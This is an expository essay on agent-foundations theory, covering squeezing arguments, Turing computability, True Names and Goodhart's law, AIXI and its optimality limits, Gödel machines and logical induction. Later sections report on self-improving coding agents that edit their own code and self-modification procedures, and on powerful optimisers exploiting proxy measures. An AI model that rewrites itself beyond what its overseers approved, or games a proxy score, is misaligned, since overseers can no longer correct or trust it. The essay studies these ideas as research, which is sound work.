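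A squeezing argument needs one formal condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal notion, another that is clearly necessary, and a theorem that the two are equivalent. The two conditions are often easy to find. Smith points out that a man over seven feet is certainly tall and a tall man is certainly over five feet, but many men are between the two heights, so no theorem can prove these conditions equivalent. The method can also fail within logic. In second-order logic "every" may also range over properties, and no mechanical system of sound rules can derive all the sentences that are true in every structure. Dean and Kurokawa quote Kreisel as admitting that for such sentences "we do not have a convincing proof", although he expected one.

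The necessary condition also depends on a choice of structures. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes examine this problem for Aristotle's theory of the syllogism, where several classes of mathematical structure could play the role that sets play in Kreisel's argument. Without criteria for choosing among these classes, they doubt that the argument links informal validity to formal validity.

Smith also disputes how much the original argument proves. Field took it to be about our intuitive notion of validity, but Smith denies that we have an intuitive notion definite enough for a squeezing argument to work on. People disagree about whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O" is valid, and about whether a contradiction implies every statement. Kreisel had already settled such questions by explaining validity as truth in all structures. On Smith's account, we start with a jumble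 of ideas and sharpen them informally in one of several possible directions. A squeezing argument can show that the result matches a formal definition only after we have done this.

This restriction matters for agent foundations. The agent that chose five dollars over ten relied on the classical rule that a false condition implies anything. A squeezing argument for classical validity supports classical logic as an account of which sentences are true in all structures, but it doesn't support using the rule to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently.

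Squeezing arguments are also hard to find in this field because researchers have many plausible necessary conditions for good reasoning or good choice but hardly any sufficient ones. For example, resisting efficient bettors may be necessary for reasoning well under time limits. A squeeze would also require a formal condition that clearly guarantees good reasoning, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have one.

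### Computation and open texture

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation is probably the best-known example of a formal definition that nearly everyone accepts. The informal notion is a function whose values a person could calculate by following fixed rules, without ingenuity and with as much time and paper as needed. Turing considered a person calculating on squared paper who, at any moment, sees only a few squares, can distinguish only finitely many symbols, and is in one of finitely many states of mind. Each step changes very little. Turing argued that a simple machine with a tape could imitate any calculation that obeys these limits.

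We can arrange this reasoning as a squeeze. A patient person could follow a Turing machine's table of rules and so compute whatever it computes. If a person can compute something by following rules, they can do so within Turing's limits. And a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable within those limits. Kreisel called Turing's analysis "quite convincing", according to Dean and Kurokawa. The claim that the Turing-computable functions are exactly the informally computable ones is a form of *Church's Thesis*. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, maintains that we can, in a sense, informally prove it, but concedes that most people disagree.

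A narrower definition of "computable" would have failed. A function is *primitive recursive* if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Nearly every function in everyday arithmetic is primitive recursive. But we can mechanically list all such programs as program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on, then define a new function whose value at n is the output of program n on input n, plus 1. Anyone can compute this function by following these instructions. But for every n, its value at n differs from program n's output on n, so no program on the list computes it. Smith cites this result against the view that nothing can be proved about an informal notion. It is also a clear heuristic falsifier of the idea that "computable" means "primitive recursive". The same argument does not work against Turing's definition, because some Turing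 machines never stop and no mechanical procedure can list exactly those that always do.

Even Turing's definition captures only one way of making the informal notion of computability precise. Smith asks what "can" means when we say that a function can be computed. It might mean that a person can compute it or that a machine can, under actual or merely possible physical laws, and with or without a time limit. Turing's definition sets no time limit, which matters when a theorem's solution is unbounded.

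Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, introduced the term *open texture* in 1945 for the way most empirical concepts leave unforeseen cases undecided. We can easily recognise a cat, but our use of the word doesn't settle whether an animal that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead would still be one. Stewart Shapiro has since argued that mathematical notions can have open texture too, using computability and Lakatos's polyhedra as examples. In his view, the notion of computability in the 1930s was not yet sharp enough to determine a single class of functions, and Turing and others helped sharpen it. If he is right, Church's Thesis was partly a decision about how to use the word "computable".

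Kreisel rejected this sort of conclusion about validity. He agreed that we know more about the informal notion after relating it to formal ones, but added "that doesn't mean that Val was vague before" (*Val* was his symbol for informal validity). Shapiro's view seems more plausible for polyhedra, since mathematicians disagreed about the picture frame. But a notion with open texture still has clear cases. The function that differs from every primitive recursive one is computable on any reasonable understanding of the word, so a definition of computability that excludes it is wrong, not just one option among several.

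Open texture complicates the idea of capture. If it is unsettled whether an informal notion applies to some case, a bridging claim about that case may be neither true nor false until someone sharpens the notion. A squeezing argument can then show that a definition matches the sharpened notion, but people may have sharpened it in a way that does not help with their original problem.

### True Names

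AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a practical reason to care about definitions. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, explains this reason using Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once people optimise for it. In a familiar story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it produced and got huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got a few enormous ones. A powerful AI system would search much harder than a factory manager for ways to score well, so a rough definition of what we want could fail badly. Wentworth uses the term *True Name* for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended even under strong optimisation.

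His example is a piece of secure equipment that gives off radio signals. The designers want to prevent an adversary from using these signals to learn what is happening inside. They might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal one, but correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is Y = X². Then XY = X³ = X, so X and XY both average 0, and the correlation between X and Y is 0. Yet an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is −1 or 1. Seeing the radio signal raises the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

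*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another on average. Three equally likely values of X give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After the adversary sees Y, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits a third of the time and 1 bit otherwise, an average of about 0.67 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.92 bits. If it were 0, X and Y would be statistically independent, and no method of analysing Y alone could improve a guess about X. Wentworth considers mutual information the right definition here because this theorem covers every possible analysis, including those the designers never thought of.

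Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One argued that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is zero, and that in a real device it will never be exactly zero. As an example, the commenter imagined flipping two independent fair coins three times each and getting heads, heads, tails with both. Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives a mutual information of about 0.92 bits, although the real value is 0.

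Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within a small amount ε of the true value of every option, then choosing the option with the best proxy score loses at most 2ε. The chosen option's true value is at most ε below its proxy score, and the best option's true value is at most ε above that same score, because its own proxy score is no higher. Serious failures therefore require a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. The number of nails a factory makes is a reasonable measure of its output as long as the nails are ordinary, and it fails only when the factory starts making a different sort of object.

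The reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the error is small for *every* option, including strange ones that nobody has examined but a powerful optimiser might find. The commenter also pointed out that finite samples can't guarantee even an approximate value for mutual information. Wentworth answered that designers don't need a method that works for all systems. No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely write software that avoids infinite loops. This is a good answer for software, where the designers know the rules exactly, but a weaker one for a physical device, which may give off signals that nobody has modelled, such as vibrations.

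Another commenter's objection is more damaging to the example, because it applies even if every quantity is known exactly. Suppose the secret key and the device's electricity use are independent random bits, and the radio signal is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who observes both can work out the key with certainty. The theorem about mutual information is still true, but the bridging claim has a hidden assumption that the adversary has no other relevant information, which is false here. The designers can repair the requirement by demanding zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary observes, taken together, but they then have to know what that includes.

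A third commenter, who mostly agreed with the essay, doubted that surviving optimisation makes a definition right. The commenter argued that robustness may only be a consequence of having the right definition, just as resistance to being pushed is a consequence of inertia rather than its definition. Wentworth accepted the point. In the essay, his "acid test" is to prove, mathematically and by experiment, that systems satisfying a definition also have the other properties we expect of the informal notion. Garrabrant and colleagues support their criterion for logical induction in a similar way. Such evidence can be strong, but it depends on which properties people thought to ask for.

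Some important notions may also lack a True Name. Some commenters doubted that human values have one, since people's preferences come from a lifetime of experience and often conflict. Wentworth thinks things often look messy only because nobody has found the right concepts yet, and says he once wrongly saw biology as inherently messy. His examples show that some notions have robust definitions, which refutes the view that all proxies must fail, but they give little reason to expect one for human values.

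### Machine-checked proofs

In 2026 AI systems made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce, but a checker certifies only that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, not that it answers the intended question. In September, OpenAI published a checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the proof used a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The official prize problem permits such a force, but the result left open whether a fluid could blow up without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved in November that it could, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Proofs about software have similar limits. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much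 larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Someone who asks whether the library is safe may also need to know about larger inputs, other programs, and multithreaded programs.

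## What a solution with unlimited computing power shows

Many programs in agent foundations are *unbounded solutions*, meaning that they solve a problem but need unlimited computing power, or more than the physical universe could supply. Outside reviewers criticised MIRI's work for this in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the search for such solutions *unbounded analysis* and defends it.

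### The argument from chess

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly five steps.

1. An unlimited computer can do anything a limited one can, because it can run the same program. So if nobody can write a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can write one that solves it with less.
2. Someone who cannot write even the program for the unlimited computer doesn't yet understand what kind of work the problem requires.
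3. It is easier to clear up this confusion without worrying about speed, because a practical program contains many details that hide its main idea.
4. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI if it ran on an unlimited computer.
5. Researchers should therefore start by looking for unbounded solutions to parts of that problem.

His main example is chess. Poe's 1836 essay, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*, is about a famous automaton, a figure dressed as a Turk that played chess against members of the public. Poe concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He compared the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In algebra each step follows inevitably from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out. In chess, players can choose among many moves at each turn, and Poe thought this proved mathematically that a mind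 controlled the automaton. He had noticed that chess has a huge number of possible continuations, which is what makes it hard for a computer, but he knew of no procedure for searching through them.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle play perfect chess. The machine lists every possible continuation to the end of the game and labels each final position a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. The list is finite because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine checking a million variations a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. This understates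 the time, since checking 10^120 variations at that rate would take more than 10^106 years.

For a real machine, Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. The machine then works backwards as before. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White chooses the first. This program has the same structure as the ideal one, but uses estimates instead of exact values. In 1997, 47 years later, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. To get that far, programmers had needed several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips continuations that cannot affect the choice of move.

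Chess fits the argument well, but Shannon's paper also mentions two machines that don't fit as neatly. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built one that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending, 36 years before Shannon described the full search. The other machine played Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, perfectly by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. Neither machine used a shortened version of an exhaustive search. Both are consistent with step 1, since their methods would also work on an unlimited computer. But they suggest that people don't always need to find an unbounded solution first, which bears on step 3 because that step is a claim about what researchers find easiest.

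Poe's second argument, in the original printing in the Southern Literary Messenger, was that the automaton could not be a real machine because it sometimes lost. He thought a real machine would always win, since building one that wins every game is no harder in principle than building one that wins a single game. Shannon calls this a non sequitur. The argument is nearly right for a machine with unlimited computing power, which could search exhaustively in every game and would never lose from a position where it could force at least a draw. It is wrong for a limited machine, which can look far enough ahead in some positions but not in others. Poe's mistake here was to reason about a real machine as if it had unlimited power, while his first argument failed because he lacked an unbounded solution.

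### Problems that consist in a limit

Step 1 assumes that the problem stays the same when the limit on computing power is removed. This is true of chess. The best move in a position is the same whether or not anyone has time to find it, so the limit makes the problem harder without changing what counts as a solution.

The remote digit of π does not meet this condition. An unlimited computer would calculate the digit and give "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" a probability of 1 or 0, but the informal problem was what probability to give when there is no time for the calculation. We could keep the time limit by requiring the unlimited computer to answer within, for example, a billion steps. Step 1 is then true, but the extra power is useless and the problem is no easier to study. Or we could remove the time limit, which makes the problem easy but changes the question. Logical uncertainty exists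 only because reasoners have not worked everything out, so a method that does work everything out cannot solve the original problem.

Step 1 can even be false. In the encryption system RSA, the recipient publishes a number n, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can use n to encrypt a message, but decrypting it quickly requires the primes. Strangers can therefore exchange secrets as long as eavesdroppers cannot factor n in time. If everyone had unlimited computers, eavesdroppers could factor n at once and defeat any other public-key system by trying every possible private key. Unlimited computing power would therefore prevent a solution to a problem that limited computers can apparently solve.

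A defender can reply that only the person solving the problem should get unlimited computing power. Step 1 then holds for encryption, but the condition fits agent foundations less well, because an agent that is part of its world may have to deal with successors, copies and rivals that have as much computing power as it does.

Yudkowsky recognises that removing a limit can remove the problem. For example, an agent building its own successor could use unlimited computing power to simulate the successor in full, but that would rule out the smarter successors that the original question was about. He therefore requires that the agent be able to approve its successor on general grounds, without predicting each of its actions, though it may still use unlimited computing power to search for proofs. Researchers worked on this version for years without finding a fully satisfactory solution, which suggests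 that it still contained at least part of the original difficulty.

He also warns against hiding the difficulty in an undefined term. For example, someone might propose an agent that calculates its actions' effects on the world, plus a term for the actions' effects on its own hardware, without explaining how to calculate that term. Nobody could program this agent, even for a computer with unlimited power, so it isn't an unbounded solution.

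The added requirement is good, but it weakens the argument for unbounded analysis. Researchers have to decide which limits belong to the problem before they remove the others, and they may decide wrongly if they are confused about the problem. Yudkowsky's advice to be suspicious when a paper is too easy to write is useful, though some trivial solutions may take a lot of work to find.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough to start computing. He offers AIXI both as a definition of the general problem of intelligence and as a solution that assumes unlimited computing power.

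In Hutter's model, an agent acts at each step, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. With an accurate model of the environment, it could search through possible futures much as Shannon's machine does. AIXI is not given such a model, so it considers every program that the environment might be.

1. Take every program q that could produce the environment's responses, and discard those that disagree with what has happened so far.
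2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count for most.
3. For each *policy* p, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, calculate V(p, q), the total future reward that p would earn if q were the environment.
4. Add these up over all the programs to get V(p) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · V(p, q).
5. Take the next action recommended by the policy with the highest V(p), observe the result, and start again.

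Suppose an agent with one turn left can pull a left or a right lever, and only three programs, of 3, 5 and 6 bits, are consistent with its past. The left lever gives a reward of 1 only under the first program, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 only under the second and third. The left lever scores 2^-3 = 1/8 and the right one scores 2^-5 + 2^-6 = 3/64, so the agent pulls the left. If the agent had more turns and the left lever gave no reward, it would discard the first program and switch to the right lever.

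AIXI is uncomputable because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify which ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not even *limit computable*. A function is limit computable if some program gives a series of provisional answers that approach the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. The paper argues that an ideal agent needs at least this property, or it would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI lacks it partly because two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that only approximates the values may never find out whether they are tied. Another reason is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future includes only futures in which the environment never stops responding.

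Both faults can be repaired by letting the agent take any action whose value is within a small amount ε of the best, and by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable. AIXI's uncomputability is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, because an ordinary program can approximate a slightly different agent. But nothing guarantees when the program's provisional answers will become good, and they may stay poor for longer than anyone can wait.

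AIXI also leaves out part of the problem. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two separate machines that exchange symbols, and neither can access the other's working memory. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that an action might damage or rewrite its own program. Hutter discusses the related problem of a robot that may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and so never get the chance to learn to recharge it. AIXI also considers only environments that are much easier to compute than it is, so in general its hypotheses exclude worlds containing another AIXI. Researchers later devised *reflective oracles* to let equally powerful idealised agents reason about one another. In the terms of *Embedded Agency*, AIXI solves Alexei's problem, but more computing power would not enable it to solve Emmy's.

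### AIXItl and the fastest algorithm

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl. Its two main limits are the program length l and the number of computing steps t per turn. It searches through programs that could control the agent, rather than through environments. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.

1. List every string of symbols up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
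2. Discard programs longer than l bits, and stop any program that uses more than t steps in a turn.
3. On each turn, run all the remaining programs and take the action of the one with the highest estimate.

Each turn takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is 1,000, each program is at most 125 bytes long, about the length of a sentence. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, so even if t were 1, a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^283 seconds per turn, far longer than the age of the universe. Listing the proofs beforehand takes much longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

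Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. In this theorem, one program is effectively at least as intelligent as another if its estimate of future reward is always at least as high. Hutter's rough summary, that AIXItl is a computable solution to AI problems if any exists, is too strong. A program might drive a car superbly but be unable to support a high estimate of its future reward with a proof. It could still qualify by always giving an estimate of 0, but AIXItl would then choose the action of some other program. Hutter lists this limitation himself. Another is that a program may have to continue a plan that a different program started, like a chess player taking over someone else's game.

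His most surprising construction appeared a year earlier. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any correct program, however slow, and runs three processes at once. The first takes 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs, looking for one that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time bound. The second also takes 10% and works out these bounds for the current input. The third takes the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. For any program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

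5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where t_p(x) is the proved bound on p's running time, and d_p and c_p are constants that do not depend on x. For example, nobody knew whether two n × n tables of numbers could be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If a provably correct method with that speed exists, Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of about 5 of it for large enough n, although nobody has to discover the method.

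The difficulty is the constant c_p. It is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L² times an unknown constant, where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. For a 1,000-bit proof, this is nearly 10^309 steps, leaving out the unknown constant. In the limit c_p is irrelevant, because t_p(x) eventually exceeds it for any problem whose running time keeps growing. But for every input anyone will ever use, nearly all the time goes into searching for proofs. Hutter presents the paper partly as a warning about ignoring constants. He also asks whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs tends to produce programs that are slow in practice, and says the evidence so far supports this.

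The theorem settles the informal problem of whether a single procedure can match the growth rate of every provably good one. This is remarkable because some problems have no fastest program, since each program can be beaten by another, yet restricting attention to programs with proofs is enough. But the theorem does not provide a fast way to solve a given problem. It doesn't help with the 10^100th digit of π, because Hutter's algorithm can only match a fast method that exists, and no known method is fast enough. The title also limits the result to "well-defined" problems. Hutter says that the theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems, which include most of those that motivate agent foundations.

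### AIXI's optimality theorems

Nobody can run AIXI, so the case for it as an ideal rests on theorems. Hutter proved that it is optimal in several senses, and he argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter examined how much these theorems establish.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy has it too when the environments include all computable ones. Any two policies that behave differently must at some point choose different actions after the same history. There is a simple environment that produces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent chooses the first policy's action and no reward if it chooses any other. The second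 policy does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as the first in every environment. Even an agent that always does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal, so proving that AIXI is Pareto optimal gives no reason to think it is intelligent.

A second result concerns AIXI's dependence on the choice of programming language. AIXI weights environments by the length of their programs, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice matters little for a system that only predicts, because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent mostly learns about the actions it takes, so a bad initial belief can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that belief.

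Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case, the *dogmatic prior*. They take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and choose a language that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. If the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of this environment over the usual mixture, they stay there as long as the agent follows π, because both make the same predictions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, and AIXI follows π as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01.

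The result can be worse than guessing. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, π might be a rule that gets every third digit right, for an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would stick to this rule, while an agent guessing at random would average 1/2. (If the agent cares only about the next reward, no threat of later punishment can affect it, and AIXI does succeed at prediction.)

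Even if only a perverse language would produce such a prior, requiring that programs translate easily between the chosen language and an ordinary one would not reliably exclude perverse languages. In the example above, running an ordinary program in the dogmatic language takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes a program not much longer than a description of π, which is short if π is simple. The test also requires someone to choose the ordinary language first. The example therefore shows that the definition of AIXI alone does not guarantee good behaviour, but not that a sensible language would make AIXI behave badly.

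Leike and Hutter go through the other proposed standards and conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of language.

| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The most reward possible in the actual environment | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
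| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest average reward over all environments, with short programs counting more | The winner depends on the language |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment | No agent can meet it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same, but only on average over time | AIXI does not meet it |

An agent called BayesExp, which does extra exploration, does meet the last standard, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable agent based on it. But Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where every available action is equally bad and so any of them counts as the best possible.

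These results count both for and against unbounded analysis. AIXI's faults don't come from a shortage of computing power, so they would have been hard to isolate in a practical program with many other weaknesses. Leike and Hutter could prove them only because Hutter had defined AIXI exactly. But although AIXI was a complete program for an unlimited computer, defining it did not settle what an intelligent agent should do in an unknown environment. Being able to write such a program may be necessary for understanding a problem, but it isn't sufficient.

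### Gödel machines

Another test of unbounded analysis is whether people who build practical systems use the ideal ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, from 2003, is a design for a self-improving program. According to the summary in *2006* (2007), it begins with axioms describing its hardware, its software, its goal and whatever is known about its environment. It then searches through pairs of a proof and a program. When it finds a proof that using the paired program to rewrite its software would serve its goal better, it runs the program. The rewrite may change anything, including the part that searches for proofs.

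*Gödel Machines* states that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that is good in the short term but blocks a better one. This is because the proof must compare making the change now with continuing to search for alternatives. The guarantee is relative to what the axioms can prove. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find a useful one either. This seems to equate being useful with being provably useful, since people often find improvements by trying things out.

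The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a system of this kind that runs on real computers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that most changes to an AI system can't, in practice, be proved to help. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool might improve its work or confuse it, depending on how its underlying model was trained. Their system therefore tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

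The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, built on a fixed language model. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues found that the system did worse if the agent making the changes never improved, or if the system always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

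The system shares the Gödel machine's general idea of a program that rewrites itself after checking that the change is worthwhile. But it uses tests instead of proofs, so the optimality theorem no longer applies. A system that relies on tests can get stuck, which the theorem had ruled out for the original design, so Zhang and colleagues keep an archive, an idea they take from research on evolution and open-ended search. The rules for managing the archive are fixed, so the system cannot rewrite every part of itself. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that does better on coding tests will be better at improving itself. This is plausible, since improving itself is a coding task, but it is an assumption about the tests and does not follow from Schmidhuber's theorem.

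Shannon's ideal chess player gave much more specific guidance. His practical program used the same backward calculation, so looking further ahead or scoring positions more accurately should bring its play closer to perfect. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not related to its ideal in this way, because running more tests does not bring it closer to finding a proof.

Later systems have taken more from the original design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that *Hyperagents* can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. Its designers intend this measure to approximate the Gödel machine's ideal, which brings the system closer to Shannon's method. A change that scores badly today may still lead to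 better agents later, and the original machine's proofs had to cover such consequences.

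## Logical induction and guarantees that hold only in the limit

A reasoner with unlimited computing power has no logical uncertainty, so a theory of logical uncertainty has to limit the reasoner in some way. MIRI published two papers in April 2016 that do this, and *Logical Induction* later combined their advantages. All three describe computable methods, but their theorems are mostly about how those methods eventually behave. Critics asked what they imply about a reasoner that needs an answer now.

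### Two partial methods

The first paper, *Inductive Coherence*, describes a program that takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns a provisional probability M(n, φ). As n grows, the program does more work, and its answers for each sentence approach a limit, which is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. This is easy to achieve, because a program could answer 0 to everything and switch to 1 whenever it found a proof. *Inductive Coherence* therefore also requires the program's answers to be consistent with logical relationships before they settle. For example, if two claims are known to exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even when the program can't yet settle either claim.

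The second paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about learning from patterns. A forecaster predicts the results of many computations, but later results take longer and longer to arrive. If the nth result arrives e^n steps after the prediction, only six results have arrived after 1,000 steps, so the forecaster has little to learn from. No method can always keep up with the best of a group of experts under such delays. The paper's algorithm has a weaker guarantee. If one of the experts always makes the best possible prediction given the results so far, the algorithm's predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

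Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to assess both papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains several objections to the papers' use of limits. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both papers, answered many of the reviewers' comments in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that neither paper is particularly compelling on its own, a view he had also put in writing before the reviews. He was interested in the relationship between them, because the simplest ways of respecting logical relationships and of learning statistical patterns seemed incompatible.

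### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer pointed out that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes double-exponential time. A double-exponential function such as 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 10^308 when n is 10. Another reviewer expected any method that lists all proofs to become unmanageable before it produced reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He wrote that the existing ideal methods of induction were uncomputable and didn't cover mathematical conjectures or the outputs of programs, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. This is a fair answer to the question of whether a computable method exists, but a weaker answer to the first reviewer's complaint that the paper is about reasoning with limited resources and doesn't discuss how many resources its own method needs.

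The same reviewer imagined someone who has to make a decision soon, can only use the program's answer for a small n, and needs to know whether that answer is close to its limit. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could decide this in general, which would make the method of little use for approximating real probabilities. Soares did not respond to this point, and the suspicion is correct.

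One of Open Philanthropy's advisers raised a safety problem. The guarantee in *Inductive Coherence* allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. But a system that overlooks a pattern could be safe if it stays suitably unsure. The adviser therefore wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a popular way to train AI systems by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and had developed a modified version, double Q-learning, to fix this.

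Soares agreed that such research was valuable but thought other machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He described MIRI's work as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. This explains why someone might study limits first, but it is consistent with the adviser's point that the theorem permits unjustified certainty at any finite time.

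The sharpest criticism came from a reviewer of the second paper, who also disputed one of the lemmas in its proof. The reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power in work on a question that arises from a lack of computing power. Soares did not answer this directly either, but he described the situation the paper was trying to model. A process runs all possible programs side by side and announces each result when it arrives, and the forecaster has to learn from these announcements to predict later ones. The delays preserve part of the original problem, because the forecaster must predict each result before it is known. But the reviewer is partly right, since the forecaster can do unlimited computation between predictions.

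### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* restricts computing power in a different way. It requires that no fast betting strategy can take unlimited money from the reasoner, though the reasoner itself can be slow. Garrabrant and colleagues model this as a market where the reasoner's probabilities are prices. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices.

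New theorems reach the market through a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that has a proof from Peano's axioms of at most n characters. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ.

A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, which may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

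Strategies must also be continuous, so a small change in a price can't cause a jump in the number of shares traded. This requirement is needed to handle self-referential sentences. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise χ is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price, but one that switches gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

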